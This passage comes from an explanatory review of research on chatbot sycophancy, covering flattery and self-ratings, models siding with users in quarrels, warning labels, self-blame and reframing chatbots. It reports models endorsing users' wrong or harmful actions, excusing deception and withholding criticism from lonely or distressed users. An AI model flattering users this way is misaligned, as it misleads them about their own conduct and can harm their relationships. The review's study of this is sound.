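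A fifth group used the chatbot that made people feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8 per cent found the rule. This was no worse than with ordinary GPT-5.1, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the warm tone in this task. This fits what Rathje and colleagues found about facts and political attitudes. But a rule about numbers is a belief about the world rather than oneself, and participants did not rate their own insight before and after the task.

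In Batista and Griffiths' model, the chatbot confirms whatever the user already thinks, so a user who says "I'm rather dull" would get evidence of dullness. A flattering chatbot would instead tell that user they are bright. It pushes everyone in the same direction, so the average self-rating rises, as it did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. In both cases, the user's mistake is to treat a reply as evidence when the chatbot would have given it anyway.

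### What three compliments are worth

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is unusually insightful. A chatbot compliments her insight, and she thinks an unusually insightful person is three times as likely to receive that compliment as anyone else. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds of being unusually insightful by three for each compliment.

| Compliments | Her odds | Her belief | Correct belief if the chatbot compliments everyone |
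|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 50% |

Her arithmetic is right, but she uses the wrong ratio for each compliment. If the chatbot compliments everyone, an insightful person is exactly as likely to hear the compliment as a dull one. The ratio is then 1-to-1 rather than 3-to-1, so the compliments give her no reason to think she is more insightful, however many she receives.

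Real chatbots may be slightly more discerning. Suppose one compliments 90 per cent of insightful people and 80 per cent of the rest. Each compliment should then multiply a user's odds of being insightful by 1.125, so three should raise her estimate that she is insightful from 50 to 59 per cent. Even that is too high, because it treats the compliments as independent, and three compliments on the same idea are closer to one compliment repeated. She would learn more from a missing compliment. The chatbot withholds it from 10 per cent of insightful people and 20 per cent of the others, so one missing compliment should lower her estimate from 50 to 33 per cent.

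A user may also respond to praise by making a bolder claim. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a second formal model, in which a chatbot validates a hunch, the user returns with a more extreme version, and the chatbot validates that too. Even an ideal Bayesian reasoner can develop increasingly extreme beliefs this way. When the beliefs are about oneself, a similar process might contribute to grandiose delusions.

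### Do users see through it?

People who know that chatbots flatter can discount the flattery, and there is evidence that they do so when making decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people problems such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not drive people further apart than having no chat.

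Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and adjust for it, and that only an unusual amount misleads them. This could explain why ordinary GPT-4o did not make political attitudes more extreme but the version instructed to flatter did.

People may not discount praise of themselves as well as they discount advice about investments. Rathje and colleagues' participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and people can't correct for a bias they haven't noticed. Even noticing it may not be enough. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood even when they recognised that it was insincere. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured how strongly people felt they were in the right, and found that the labels changed what people thought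 of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

### Could a small lift do some good?

A slightly higher opinion of oneself may be harmless, and it may even help people whose confidence leads them to try harder. People also seem to want support from chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, which found that sycophantic AI gave people emotional and esteem support straight away. When participants could choose between styles of reply, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood.

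The same research also found that dealing with other people came to feel less satisfying over time. Overrating oneself can be harmful too, as it was for the people who overestimated their reasoning and relied too little on good advice. Self-ratings alone can't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because a rise from 60 to 65 looks the same whether the person had underrated herself or was already overconfident.

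An experiment could separate these cases by first giving people a reasoning test without telling them their scores. Some would then talk to a flattering chatbot, some to one that gave specific and accurate praise, and some to none. Afterwards, the researchers would compare self-ratings with test scores and record whether people kept going on a difficult problem and accepted a correction when they were wrong. For traits such as kindness, which have no test, friends' ratings could replace the scores. The case for flattery would be strong if it brought modest people's self-ratings closer to their scores and helped them persist, without making overconfident people harder to correct. If accurate praise did the same, there would be little reason to use flattery.

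## Advice on quarrels: users become surer they were in the right

People often ask chatbots whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. In the main study of how the answers affect them (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models took the user's side, then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. Participants whose chatbot took their side felt surer that they had been in the right, and were less willing to apologise, than those whose chatbot told them they were wrong. When participants discussed a real conflict of their own, the first group scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they felt.

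### Social sycophancy

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. That doesn't work for a quarrel, because nobody can look up whether a user was unkind to her sister. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader definition based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model shows *social sycophancy* when it protects the user's face more than the case warrants, either by excusing what the user did or by leaving a mistake uncorrected.

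One study compared replies from eight models with replies from people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models reassured the user in 76 per cent of replies, while people did so in 22 per cent. The models accepted the user's description of the problem in 90 per cent of replies, compared with 60 per cent for people.

A socially sycophantic reply can contradict the user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model answers that they did what was right for them, the reply rejects their statement but protects their self-image. The same reply could be good for someone who blames themselves too much.

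### How often the models took the user's side

For the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 on three sets of messages. The first was the set of 3,027 requests for advice. The second was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. In all 2,000, readers had blamed the poster. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

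| Messages | Models endorsed the user's action | People endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit conflicts in which readers blamed the poster | 51% | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts |
| Potentially harmful acts | 47% | No comparison |

The study's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, this figure combines the first two sets. On requests for advice, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

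These rates leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which were the majority. For the requests for advice, the counts in the Cheng and colleagues preprint allow those replies to be included. On average, models then approved in 25 per cent of replies, about twice the rate for people (12 per cent). They disapproved in 3 per cent, about a sixth of the rate for people (19 per cent).

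The approval was often subtle. Stanford University gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

The researchers allowed the models only a one-word verdict on the Reddit conflicts. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Gemini cleared the poster in 18 per cent of cases, DeepSeek in 76 per cent and Qwen in 79 per cent. The term "AI chatbots" therefore covers models that behaved very differently.

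### Reddit as the standard, and the missing side of the story

The Reddit verdict comes from the most popular comment and reflects the norms of one online community. In one conflict, a wealthy poster gave a cousin's 14-year-old daughter a Cartier ring and a designer handbag, and the girl's mother was upset at being outdone. Reddit blamed the poster, but plenty of reasonable people wouldn't. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with judgements from paid online workers, so the finding doesn't depend on Reddit alone.

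The human replies to the requests for advice also came almost entirely from Reddit. Professional columnists answered only 39 of the 3,027 requests. Strangers may be blunter than friends, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend could be smaller than the one in the table.

Like the models, Reddit's readers heard only the poster's side. That makes their verdicts more persuasive in one respect, because they blamed posters based on the posters' own accounts. But in an ordinary conversation, the other person might describe events that the user left out or didn't notice.

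Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, asked models to judge each of 1,000 conflicts twice, once from the original poster's point of view and once from the other person's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash told both people that they were not in the wrong in 43 per cent of conflicts when the researchers used the consumer app, and in 82.3 per cent when they used the API, which is meant for developers.

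This test relies less on Reddit being right, because it checks whether the verdict depends on who is asking. Clearing both people is sometimes defensible, since two people can quarrel without either behaving badly, and each account may omit what the other stresses. But these reasons are unlikely to explain 82 per cent of cases, especially as Reddit's readers had found one person at fault in every pair.

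ChatGPT-5.3 showed the opposite pattern to DeepSeek, clearing both people 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the API, so their audit may understate what ordinary ChatGPT users see.

### The three experiments

In the first two experiments, participants read one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit and imagined being the poster. In one, the poster announced a wife's pregnancy to the family at Christmas, in the home of a brother whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four cases, and GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's original reply or a version that the researchers had rewritten to give the Reddit users' verdict and reasons.

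In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers told the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite and empathic in both cases. They accepted only people who had experienced a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. The examples were ambiguous and fairly minor, to avoid distressing anyone.

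Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether their behaviour in the situation was "in the right or in the wrong". The researchers measured willingness to repair the relationship by averaging three ratings:

- whether they should apologise for what happened
- whether they should do something to make it better
- whether they should "change certain aspects" of themselves so that it wouldn't happen again

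The table compares people who got the sycophantic replies with people who got the critical ones.

| Outcome | Vignettes, varying tone (804 people) | Vignettes, varying stated source (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right, in points | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| As the percentage reported | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair, in points | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |
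| As the percentage reported | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The live chat is the best guide to ordinary use, and it produced the smallest effects. People probably have firmer opinions about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

Participants who read the vignettes also wrote a message to the other person. 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

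People preferred the sycophantic replies. In the live chat, they rated the sycophantic model 8 per cent higher for competence and 9 per cent higher for moral integrity, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues worry that this preference gives developers a reason to keep models sycophantic, especially if they train them on users' approval.

### What the percentages mean

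Each percentage is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the average of the group that got critical replies. In the live chat, that group's average for feeling in the right was a little over 4, and the difference of 1.04 is about 25 per cent of that.

The percentage depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. If they had numbered the seven options from 0 to 6, the same responses would give the critical group an average of a little over 3, and the increase would be about 33 per cent. The difference in points is easier to interpret. It is 1.04, or about a sixth of the distance between the ends of the scale.

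Cheng and colleagues also report regression coefficients, which differ slightly from the differences in the table. For the experiment that varied tone, they fitted this equation:

$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 S W$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for a critical one, and $W$ is 1 for a warm tone and 0 for a neutral one. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of sycophancy when the tone is neutral. For feeling in the right, it was 2.07 points. When the tone is warm, the effect is $\beta_1 + \beta_3$, or 2.07 − 0.07 = 2.00. The average of the two effects is about 2.04, which is the difference in the table. The live chat had no tone variable, so its coefficient (1.03) is the difference between the two groups, apart from rounding.

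### What the experiments compare

All these results compare a chatbot that tells people they were in the right with one that tells them they were in the wrong. No group talked to a neutral chatbot or to none at all. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the design therefore can't show how using AI compares with deciding alone. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people surer, the critical one may have made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

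When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, the models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did. People in the sycophantic group therefore had roughly the conversation an ordinary user would have had in 2025. The comparison group's conversations were artificial, since few people outside the study would have consulted a chatbot that insisted they were wrong.

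The live chat also can't show that anyone reached the wrong conclusion, because nobody knows who was right in those 800 conflicts. Some participants may have blamed themselves unfairly until the chatbot reassured them. But the researchers had decided the chatbot's verdict before the chats began, so participants could learn nothing from it about their own case.

### Why people became surer

Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophantic replies keep people's attention on themselves. In the live chat, the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often than the critical model did, and it raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies.

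This explanation is plausible but untested. A chatbot that has to explain why someone was wrong will talk about the person they wronged, so the difference could result from the verdict without causing the effect. A study could test this with a chatbot that tells users they were right but also describes how the other person felt. There is also some evidence against the explanation. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people no more likely to blame the other person, and no less likely to take their perspective, than one with a neutral AI.

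The reply's tone did not detectably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warm version sounded like a close friend, and the neutral version gave the same verdict in plainer language. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, especially morally, but the reply influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

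People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. Sycophancy didn't make the chatbot seem less objective. After the live chat, 7 per cent of people who had used the sycophantic model described it in their own words as unbiased or objective, compared with 8 per cent of those who had used the critical model.

### Do warning labels help?

If people can't tell that a chatbot is biased in their favour, one remedy is to tell them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports an experiment from June 2026 in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

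- The basic label said that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The sycophancy label warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact label added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These changes were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. None of the labels significantly reduced how right people felt or increased their willingness to repair the relationship.

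The paper's title slightly overstates this. The two stronger labels lowered people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only a little less than they lowered perceived objectivity (0.11). The researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15. Neither label met that standard for feeling in the right, because the data are compatible with improvements of 0.19 and 0.20.

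Even so, the labels don't look like much of a solution. The confidence interval from the earlier live chat implies that the sycophantic and critical groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations. A label with the full 0.20 effect would close only about a third of that gap.

The labels may have failed because people who saw them felt just as understood and cared for. The researchers also suggest that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Users given a general warning about flattery can still think the chatbot is right about their particular quarrel.

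### One quarrel or the whole person?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI can distort how people see themselves. In the university's account, Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, says that it makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Both claims are about character, but the main question in the study was about behaviour in one situation. People can decide that they were right not to invite a sibling to a party without thinking better of themselves in general.

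None of these experiments measured general moral self-image, so there is no evidence yet that advice about a quarrel changes it. One of the three questions about repair comes close, because it asks whether users want to change aspects of themselves, which implies that the problem lies in their character. The published results average this question with those about apologising and making things better, but Cheng and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could analyse the answers to this question separately.

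The closest test of a broader change is the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot 12 times. Those who used sycophantic AI did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person than those who used neutral AI (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). The difference was slightly larger when they compared themselves with people they knew (0.11), but still not significant. Participants rated themselves in general rather than their moral character.

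Jordan and colleagues' experiment with invented test results showed that feedback can change moral self-image. But most people already think of themselves as fairly decent, so being told that they handled a quarrel well may only confirm this. The larger effect could be on people who would otherwise have come to think a little worse of themselves. To detect that, an experiment would need to measure moral self-image before and after the conversation, and include a comparison group who talked to nobody.

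### Moral licensing as a hypothesis

If a chatbot's verdict did improve people's moral self-image, it might affect how they behave in other situations. *Moral licensing* is the idea that people who have recently shown themselves to be good feel freer to behave less well. In 2001, the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported that people who had been able to show they weren't prejudiced were then more willing to express a preference that might look prejudiced. Cheng and colleagues cite this work in their preprint and suggest that unearned approval could give people a false sense of moral credentials.

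Applied to chatbots, the hypothesis has two steps. First, a chatbot tells a user that she treated her sister fairly, and she comes to think better of her own character. Later, she feels entitled to skip a promised visit to a friend because she feels no need to prove she is a good person. Nobody has yet measured the first step, the change in moral self-image.

The drop in willingness to apologise isn't evidence of licensing, because someone who thinks she did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, whatever she thinks of her character. To test for licensing, researchers would have to look at behaviour unrelated to the quarrel. For example, they could give participants some money after the chat and let them choose how much to share with a stranger.

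The hypothesis would gain support if people kept more after a sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot only with the critical one would not be enough, because people who have just been told they behaved badly may share more to make up for it. People may also share more after a sycophantic conversation, because they have just heard that they are fair and want to live up to it.

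## Self-blame: when chatbots ease it and when they confirm it

People also tell chatbots about quarrels they already blame themselves for. Reassurance helps some of them and misleads others. Suppose two people send the same message: "I screamed at my partner last night. It was all my fault." Daniel had spent the couple's rent money and lied about it, and he screamed when his partner found the bank statement. Leila's partner reads her messages and decides which friends she may see, and she screamed when he took her phone away. The table shows what might happen to each of them.

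| | The chatbot eases the self-blame | The chatbot confirms the self-blame |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted (Daniel) | He feels better, and his partner gets no apology and no plan for the rent. | He admits the lie, apologises and starts to repay the money. |
| Unwarranted (Leila) | She begins to see her partner's control as the problem, and may tell a friend or call a helpline. | She apologises to him and tries harder not to upset him. |

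A chatbot that treats Daniel and Leila alike will fail one of them, because Daniel needs to hear that he did wrong and Leila needs to hear that she didn't.

Self-blame can be partly justified. Leila may reasonably regret screaming without being to blame for how her partner treats her. Daniel is right that he lied about the rent, but he may go on to decide that he is worthless. A good reply would confirm his behavioural self-blame (lying was wrong) and ease his characterological self-blame (he can still put it right).

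### Why therapy reduces some self-blame

Therapists who use cognitive reframing target only the self-blaming conclusions that go further than the facts. *Rewriting the Self* gives the example of moving from "I failed the exam" to "I am a failure". *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) describes how the person puts the distressing interpretation into words, weighs the evidence for it, and arrives at one that fits the situation better. This is uncomfortable because the therapist challenges the belief instead of agreeing with it. Done properly, reframing would not change Daniel's belief that he lied.

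Self-blame often goes with distress, as it did among the breast cancer patients. Unwarranted self-blame can also lead people to work on the wrong problem. Leila, for example, could spend years improving her own behaviour when her partner's behaviour is causing the trouble.

Guilt can be useful to someone who has done harm. Miceli and Castelfranchi argue that guilt focuses on responsibility for the harm, which draws the person's attention to what they can do about it, such as repaying a debt or apologizing. The experiments on quarrels fit this account, since people were more willing to make amends when their chatbot told them they were wrong. However, those experiments measured how right people felt they were, which isn't quite the same as guilt.

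### What one account leaves out

The chatbot has to tell Daniel from Leila using only what they write. Daniel may leave out the lie because he is ashamed of it. Leila may leave out the phone because she has come to think of it as normal, or because she is listing only her own faults. Strong guilt doesn't prove serious wrongdoing either, since some people feel terrible about small mistakes and others feel little guilt after doing serious harm.

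A chatbot can learn more by asking questions. "What happened just before you screamed?" would probably reveal whether the argument was over the bank statement or the phone, and "Are you ever afraid of your partner?" might reveal more. But the answers come from only one person, and a controlling partner can describe himself as the victim of someone who screams whenever he asks where she has been. If the chatbot still can't tell, it can say that if the user lied about money, they are responsible for that, but if their partner controls their phone, that is not their fault.

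### Advisers that talk people out of deserved blame

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested what models do when a user admits fault. It used 100 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", each split into about eight pieces of information. One copy of a model played the poster and revealed one piece per message. Another played an adviser, told to ask questions, point out things the poster might be missing, and not just agree. Each conflict came in three versions, with a neutral, defensive or guilt-ridden poster. The facts stayed the same, so the poster's manner should not have changed the verdict.

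Reddit readers had blamed the poster in 14 of the 100 conflicts. For those 14, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to check every reply from the advisers for 12 kinds of behaviour. When the poster was guilt-ridden, the advisers challenged the self-blame in 6 to 20 per cent of replies, depending on the model. They praised the poster's character in 19 per cent of replies to guilt-ridden posters, 13 per cent of replies to neutral posters and 7 per cent of replies to defensive ones.

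In one conversation, a poster apologised for texting someone in the middle of the night. The smallest LLaMA model (3 billion parameters) replied that the poster had done nothing wrong. In another, a brewery worker admitted taking damaged cans home although the boss had forbidden it. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA replied that it wasn't judging the worker. The 70-billion-parameter version told the worker that "deep down" they knew taking the cans wasn't entirely right, and that the boss had a valid reason for the ban.

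Chatbots push back in about 12 per cent of replies on average, but if replies were independent of each other, nearly two-thirds of eight-reply conversations would contain at least one reply that pushes back. The true share is probably lower, because such replies are likely to cluster in the same conversations.

This check covered only posters who were at fault, so it doesn't show how often the advisers said the same things to people like Leila. For indirect evidence, we can use another question the researchers asked each adviser outside the conversation, which was whether the poster was in the wrong. They recorded the probability it gave to "yes". The table shows the final probabilities for the largest model and for all seven models, averaged here.

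| Reddit's verdict | Average, neutral poster | Average, guilt-ridden poster | LLaMA-70B, neutral poster | LLaMA-70B, guilt-ridden poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster at fault | 27% | 31% | 36% | 51% |
| Poster not at fault | 21% | 21% | 6% | 11% |

On average, expressing guilt did not make the models more likely to blame people whom Reddit had cleared. That is mildly good news for Leila, although LLaMA-70B did become slightly more likely to blame such posters. The averages also show that most of the models were poor at distinguishing people Reddit had cleared from those it had blamed, even with all the facts.

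The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's, and there were only 14 conflicts. A dispute about beer cans is also very different from an abusive relationship. The instruction not to just agree may have made the advisers tougher than an ordinary chatbot, since Samanta and colleagues saw the most dramatic excuses mainly when they left out the adviser's instructions.

### How one sentence of guilt changes the verdict

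In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used a much larger set of 2,939 Reddit conflicts. They had one model add a sentence to each story without altering the events, replacing any existing sentence that conflicted with the new one. They then asked four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) who was at fault.

| Example of the added sentence | Verdicts that changed |
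|---|---|
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| None (the same story again) | 8.3% |

The sentence expressing guilt changed few verdicts beyond those that would have changed anyway. Criticism from other people had a clearer effect, moving verdicts 4.3 percentage points toward blaming the narrator. Across the three kinds of sentence meant to increase blame, 1,931 verdicts went from clearing the narrator to blaming them and 601 went the other way, whereas random changes would have roughly cancelled out.

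A model can reasonably take other people's criticism into account, since Daniel's friends, for example, may know him well and have a point. But if Leila's partner and his family keep telling her that she overreacts, she may repeat this to the chatbot, which could count their opinion as evidence against her. Defending herself might not help, since sentences in which narrators insisted they had done nothing wrong made models slightly more likely to blame them (by 1.9 points).

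These verdicts came from a prompt that demanded a verdict, which few people use when they are upset. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also sent the models some of the stories with no instructions, and had another model classify the replies. The share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 per cent to 9.2 per cent, and about a fifth of replies to the unedited stories gave no verdict. The researchers had chosen these stories to include an equal number of each kind of verdict, so 38.2 per cent isn't typical of Reddit posts. The drop still suggests that in ordinary conversation a model will rarely tell users they were wrong, even if it would say so when asked directly.

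### Lonely and distressed users hear less criticism

People who blame themselves often sound unhappy, which also affects the reply. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 200 of the Reddit posts to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions as if the narrator were someone other than the user, then sent it the same post as an ordinary user message. The second replies omitted between 27.7 per cent (Claude) and 46.3 per cent (Llama) of the critical judgements in the first.

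Flattery may not explain the whole gap. The first prompt included a request for an evaluation and the second included no request at all, so the models may sometimes have left out an evaluation because the user hadn't requested one.

The test of emotions doesn't have this problem, because the user's message was the same each time. The researchers changed only the model's instructions, adding a note about how the user had been feeling lately. The table shows how much this raised, on average, the share of critical judgements that the models withheld.

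| The user had been feeling | Rise in withheld criticism |
|---|---|
| Lonely | 12.9 points |
| Distressed | 10.3 points |
| Joyful | 7.8 points |

Even joy had an effect, so much of the increase seems to come from mentioning any emotion at all. Loneliness added about another five points. The effect also varied widely between models. Gemini withheld 17 to 25 points more criticism, depending on the emotion. Claude changed little when its instructions mentioned the user's emotion, but it changed by 16 points when users themselves said they were distressed.

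One post came from a juror who recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model asked to evaluate this called it highly unethical and possibly illegal. But when the juror was the user and had been feeling sad, the reply was that it was understandable to feel some satisfaction.

The study didn't test guilt or shame, so applying it to self-blame is an inference. If the same pattern holds, Daniel and Leila will both hear less criticism the worse they feel, but that may not be enough to help Leila. When the same researchers used posts stating unpopular opinions, negative emotions mostly made the models avoid taking a position. If a reply avoids saying who was at fault, it won't confirm Leila's self-blame, but she won't hear that her partner's behaviour is wrong either.

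### A chatbot that challenges beliefs after a breakup

All of this evidence concerns the content of models' replies. There is less evidence on how those replies affect people who blame themselves. None of the three user studies described below measured self-blame with a separate scale or set out to recruit victims of abuse or assault.

The strongest of them is a randomised trial by Menzel and colleagues of 254 adults in the United States and United Kingdom who had been through a breakup, on average about 18 months earlier. The researchers assigned 121 of them to one conversation of about 20 minutes with *overit*, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other 133 only filled in surveys.

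The chatbot asks about the breakup and looks for a "core limiting belief", such as "I'm not good enough". Its instructions include listening for self-blame. It explores the evidence for and against the belief, helps the user imagine other explanations, and asks what has changed in their thinking. The researchers expected that a model given one long prompt would drift into agreeing with the user, so they gave it only the instructions for the current stage and used a separate call to the same model to check whether it had really challenged the belief.

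The trial measured distress with a 16-question scale that runs from 16 to 64 points. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among people who used the chatbot and by 3.7 points among those who didn't, counting only those who answered both surveys. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, so the chatbot may mainly have sped up a recovery that was already under way.

The comparison group had no conversation, so the trial can't show that challenging people's beliefs was what helped. Talking to any sympathetic chatbot, or writing about the breakup for 20 minutes, might have worked just as well. About a third of participants also didn't complete the one-week survey.

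Lower distress doesn't show that people blamed themselves less, because someone can feel less distressed about a breakup and still think they caused it. Some participants described a change in self-blame, but in different directions. One concluded that they had been "carrying the blame" even though they had done their best and someone they trusted had failed them. Another concluded that they were lonely because they had put up a wall, which they called self-sabotage. Both may be right, but the chatbot had only each participant's account and not their former partner's.

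The design also assumes that every user has a limiting belief, because the chatbot must identify one before it can move on to imagining other explanations. This suits someone who thinks a breakup proves they are unlovable better than someone who cheated and correctly thinks that this ended the relationship. The chatbot would explore the evidence for the second person's belief, but would then still look for an alternative.

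A better test of self-blame would ask people, before and after using the chatbot, how much they blame their actions and how much they blame their character. It would also compare *overit* with a chatbot that only listens. Researchers could more easily judge whether a fall in self-blame was an improvement if they studied victims of assault rather than people going through an ordinary breakup, because responsibility for an assault lies with the attacker. Such a study would need clinical support on hand.

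### When AI rewrites the user's story

*Rewriting the Self* describes a more direct intervention. In the summer of 2024, 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, interpreting the events more constructively. Participants answered the same questions about their own text and the AI's version.

| Measure | Scale | Average change |
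|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1 to 5 | −0.61 |
| Intensity of emotion | 1 to 10 | −1.39 |
| How well the text fitted their current self | 1 to 5 | −1.29 |
| How well it fitted the self they aspired to | 1 to 5 | +0.61 |
| How far the text felt like their own | 1 to 5 | −1.93 |

On average, participants felt better but recognised themselves less in the rewritten version. Some of this is to be expected when reframing works. If a woman writes that she ruined a project and the rewrite describes one mistake made under pressure, the rewrite should fit her current view of herself less well, though it may be more accurate. Nobody checked the rewrites against the facts, so a low rating for fit could mean that the rewrite was wrong or just unfamiliar.

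The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. Participants compared the AI's text with something they had just written themselves, and a version by a friend or therapist, which the study didn't test, would probably have felt less like their own too. The study also had no group that only reread its own text, so some of the fall in negative feelings may have come from writing the story down or from a few minutes passing.

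The questionnaire measured how ashamed people felt, but the published result averages this with how afraid, nervous, upset and hostile they felt, so the interviews give a better idea of what happened to self-blame. One woman who had been blaming herself said the rewrite reassured her that she had already made an effort and had missed her goal for specific reasons. She was still stressed but judged herself less harshly. A man who had failed to help a neighbour felt less alone with the problem after reading a version that presented it as one for the whole community. Whether he deserved that relief depends on how much he could have done for his neighbour, which GPT-4o had no way of knowing.

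The positive version made other participants feel worse. One man couldn't visit his family because of his visa, but according to the rewrite, he could find ways to stay connected. He said he felt inadequate because he couldn't take the steps it assumed. Another participant said the excessive positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". Both texts were meant to encourage, but the contrast with an ideal self gave these readers a new reason to find fault with themselves.

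### People who ask because they want to know

Some people who wonder whether they were wrong want an objective answer rather than comfort. *From Content to Strategy* reports interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for relationship advice. Most said friends and family tend to support them unconditionally, which discourages them from questioning their own judgement. They saw AI as a neutral third party. One 19-year-old student sometimes wondered whether she had done something wrong, and felt that only AI would give her an objective answer.

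The student's friends may well be too kind, but the models that Li, Menon and colleagues tested also often withheld criticism from the person they were talking to. If she had behaved badly, she could easily mistake the lack of criticism for proof that she hadn't. She would probably get a franker answer by pasting in the same story and asking the chatbot to evaluate the narrator's actions.

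## What real conversations show: moral verdicts and grand self-images

The evidence so far comes mostly from experiments with volunteers and tests on Reddit posts. Two studies of real conversations show what people ask chatbots about themselves when no researcher has chosen the topic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people whose messages showed delusional thinking.

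Some Claude users asked it to judge their conduct and accepted its verdict. Several of the 19 people came to believe that they had supernatural powers or had made historic discoveries. But neither study measured people's beliefs about themselves before and after the conversations. Both show what users and chatbots wrote, which is only indirect evidence of how far the chatbots changed anyone's mind.

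### Rating conversations that nobody read

Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. The lead author worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product. To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233, or about 7 per cent.
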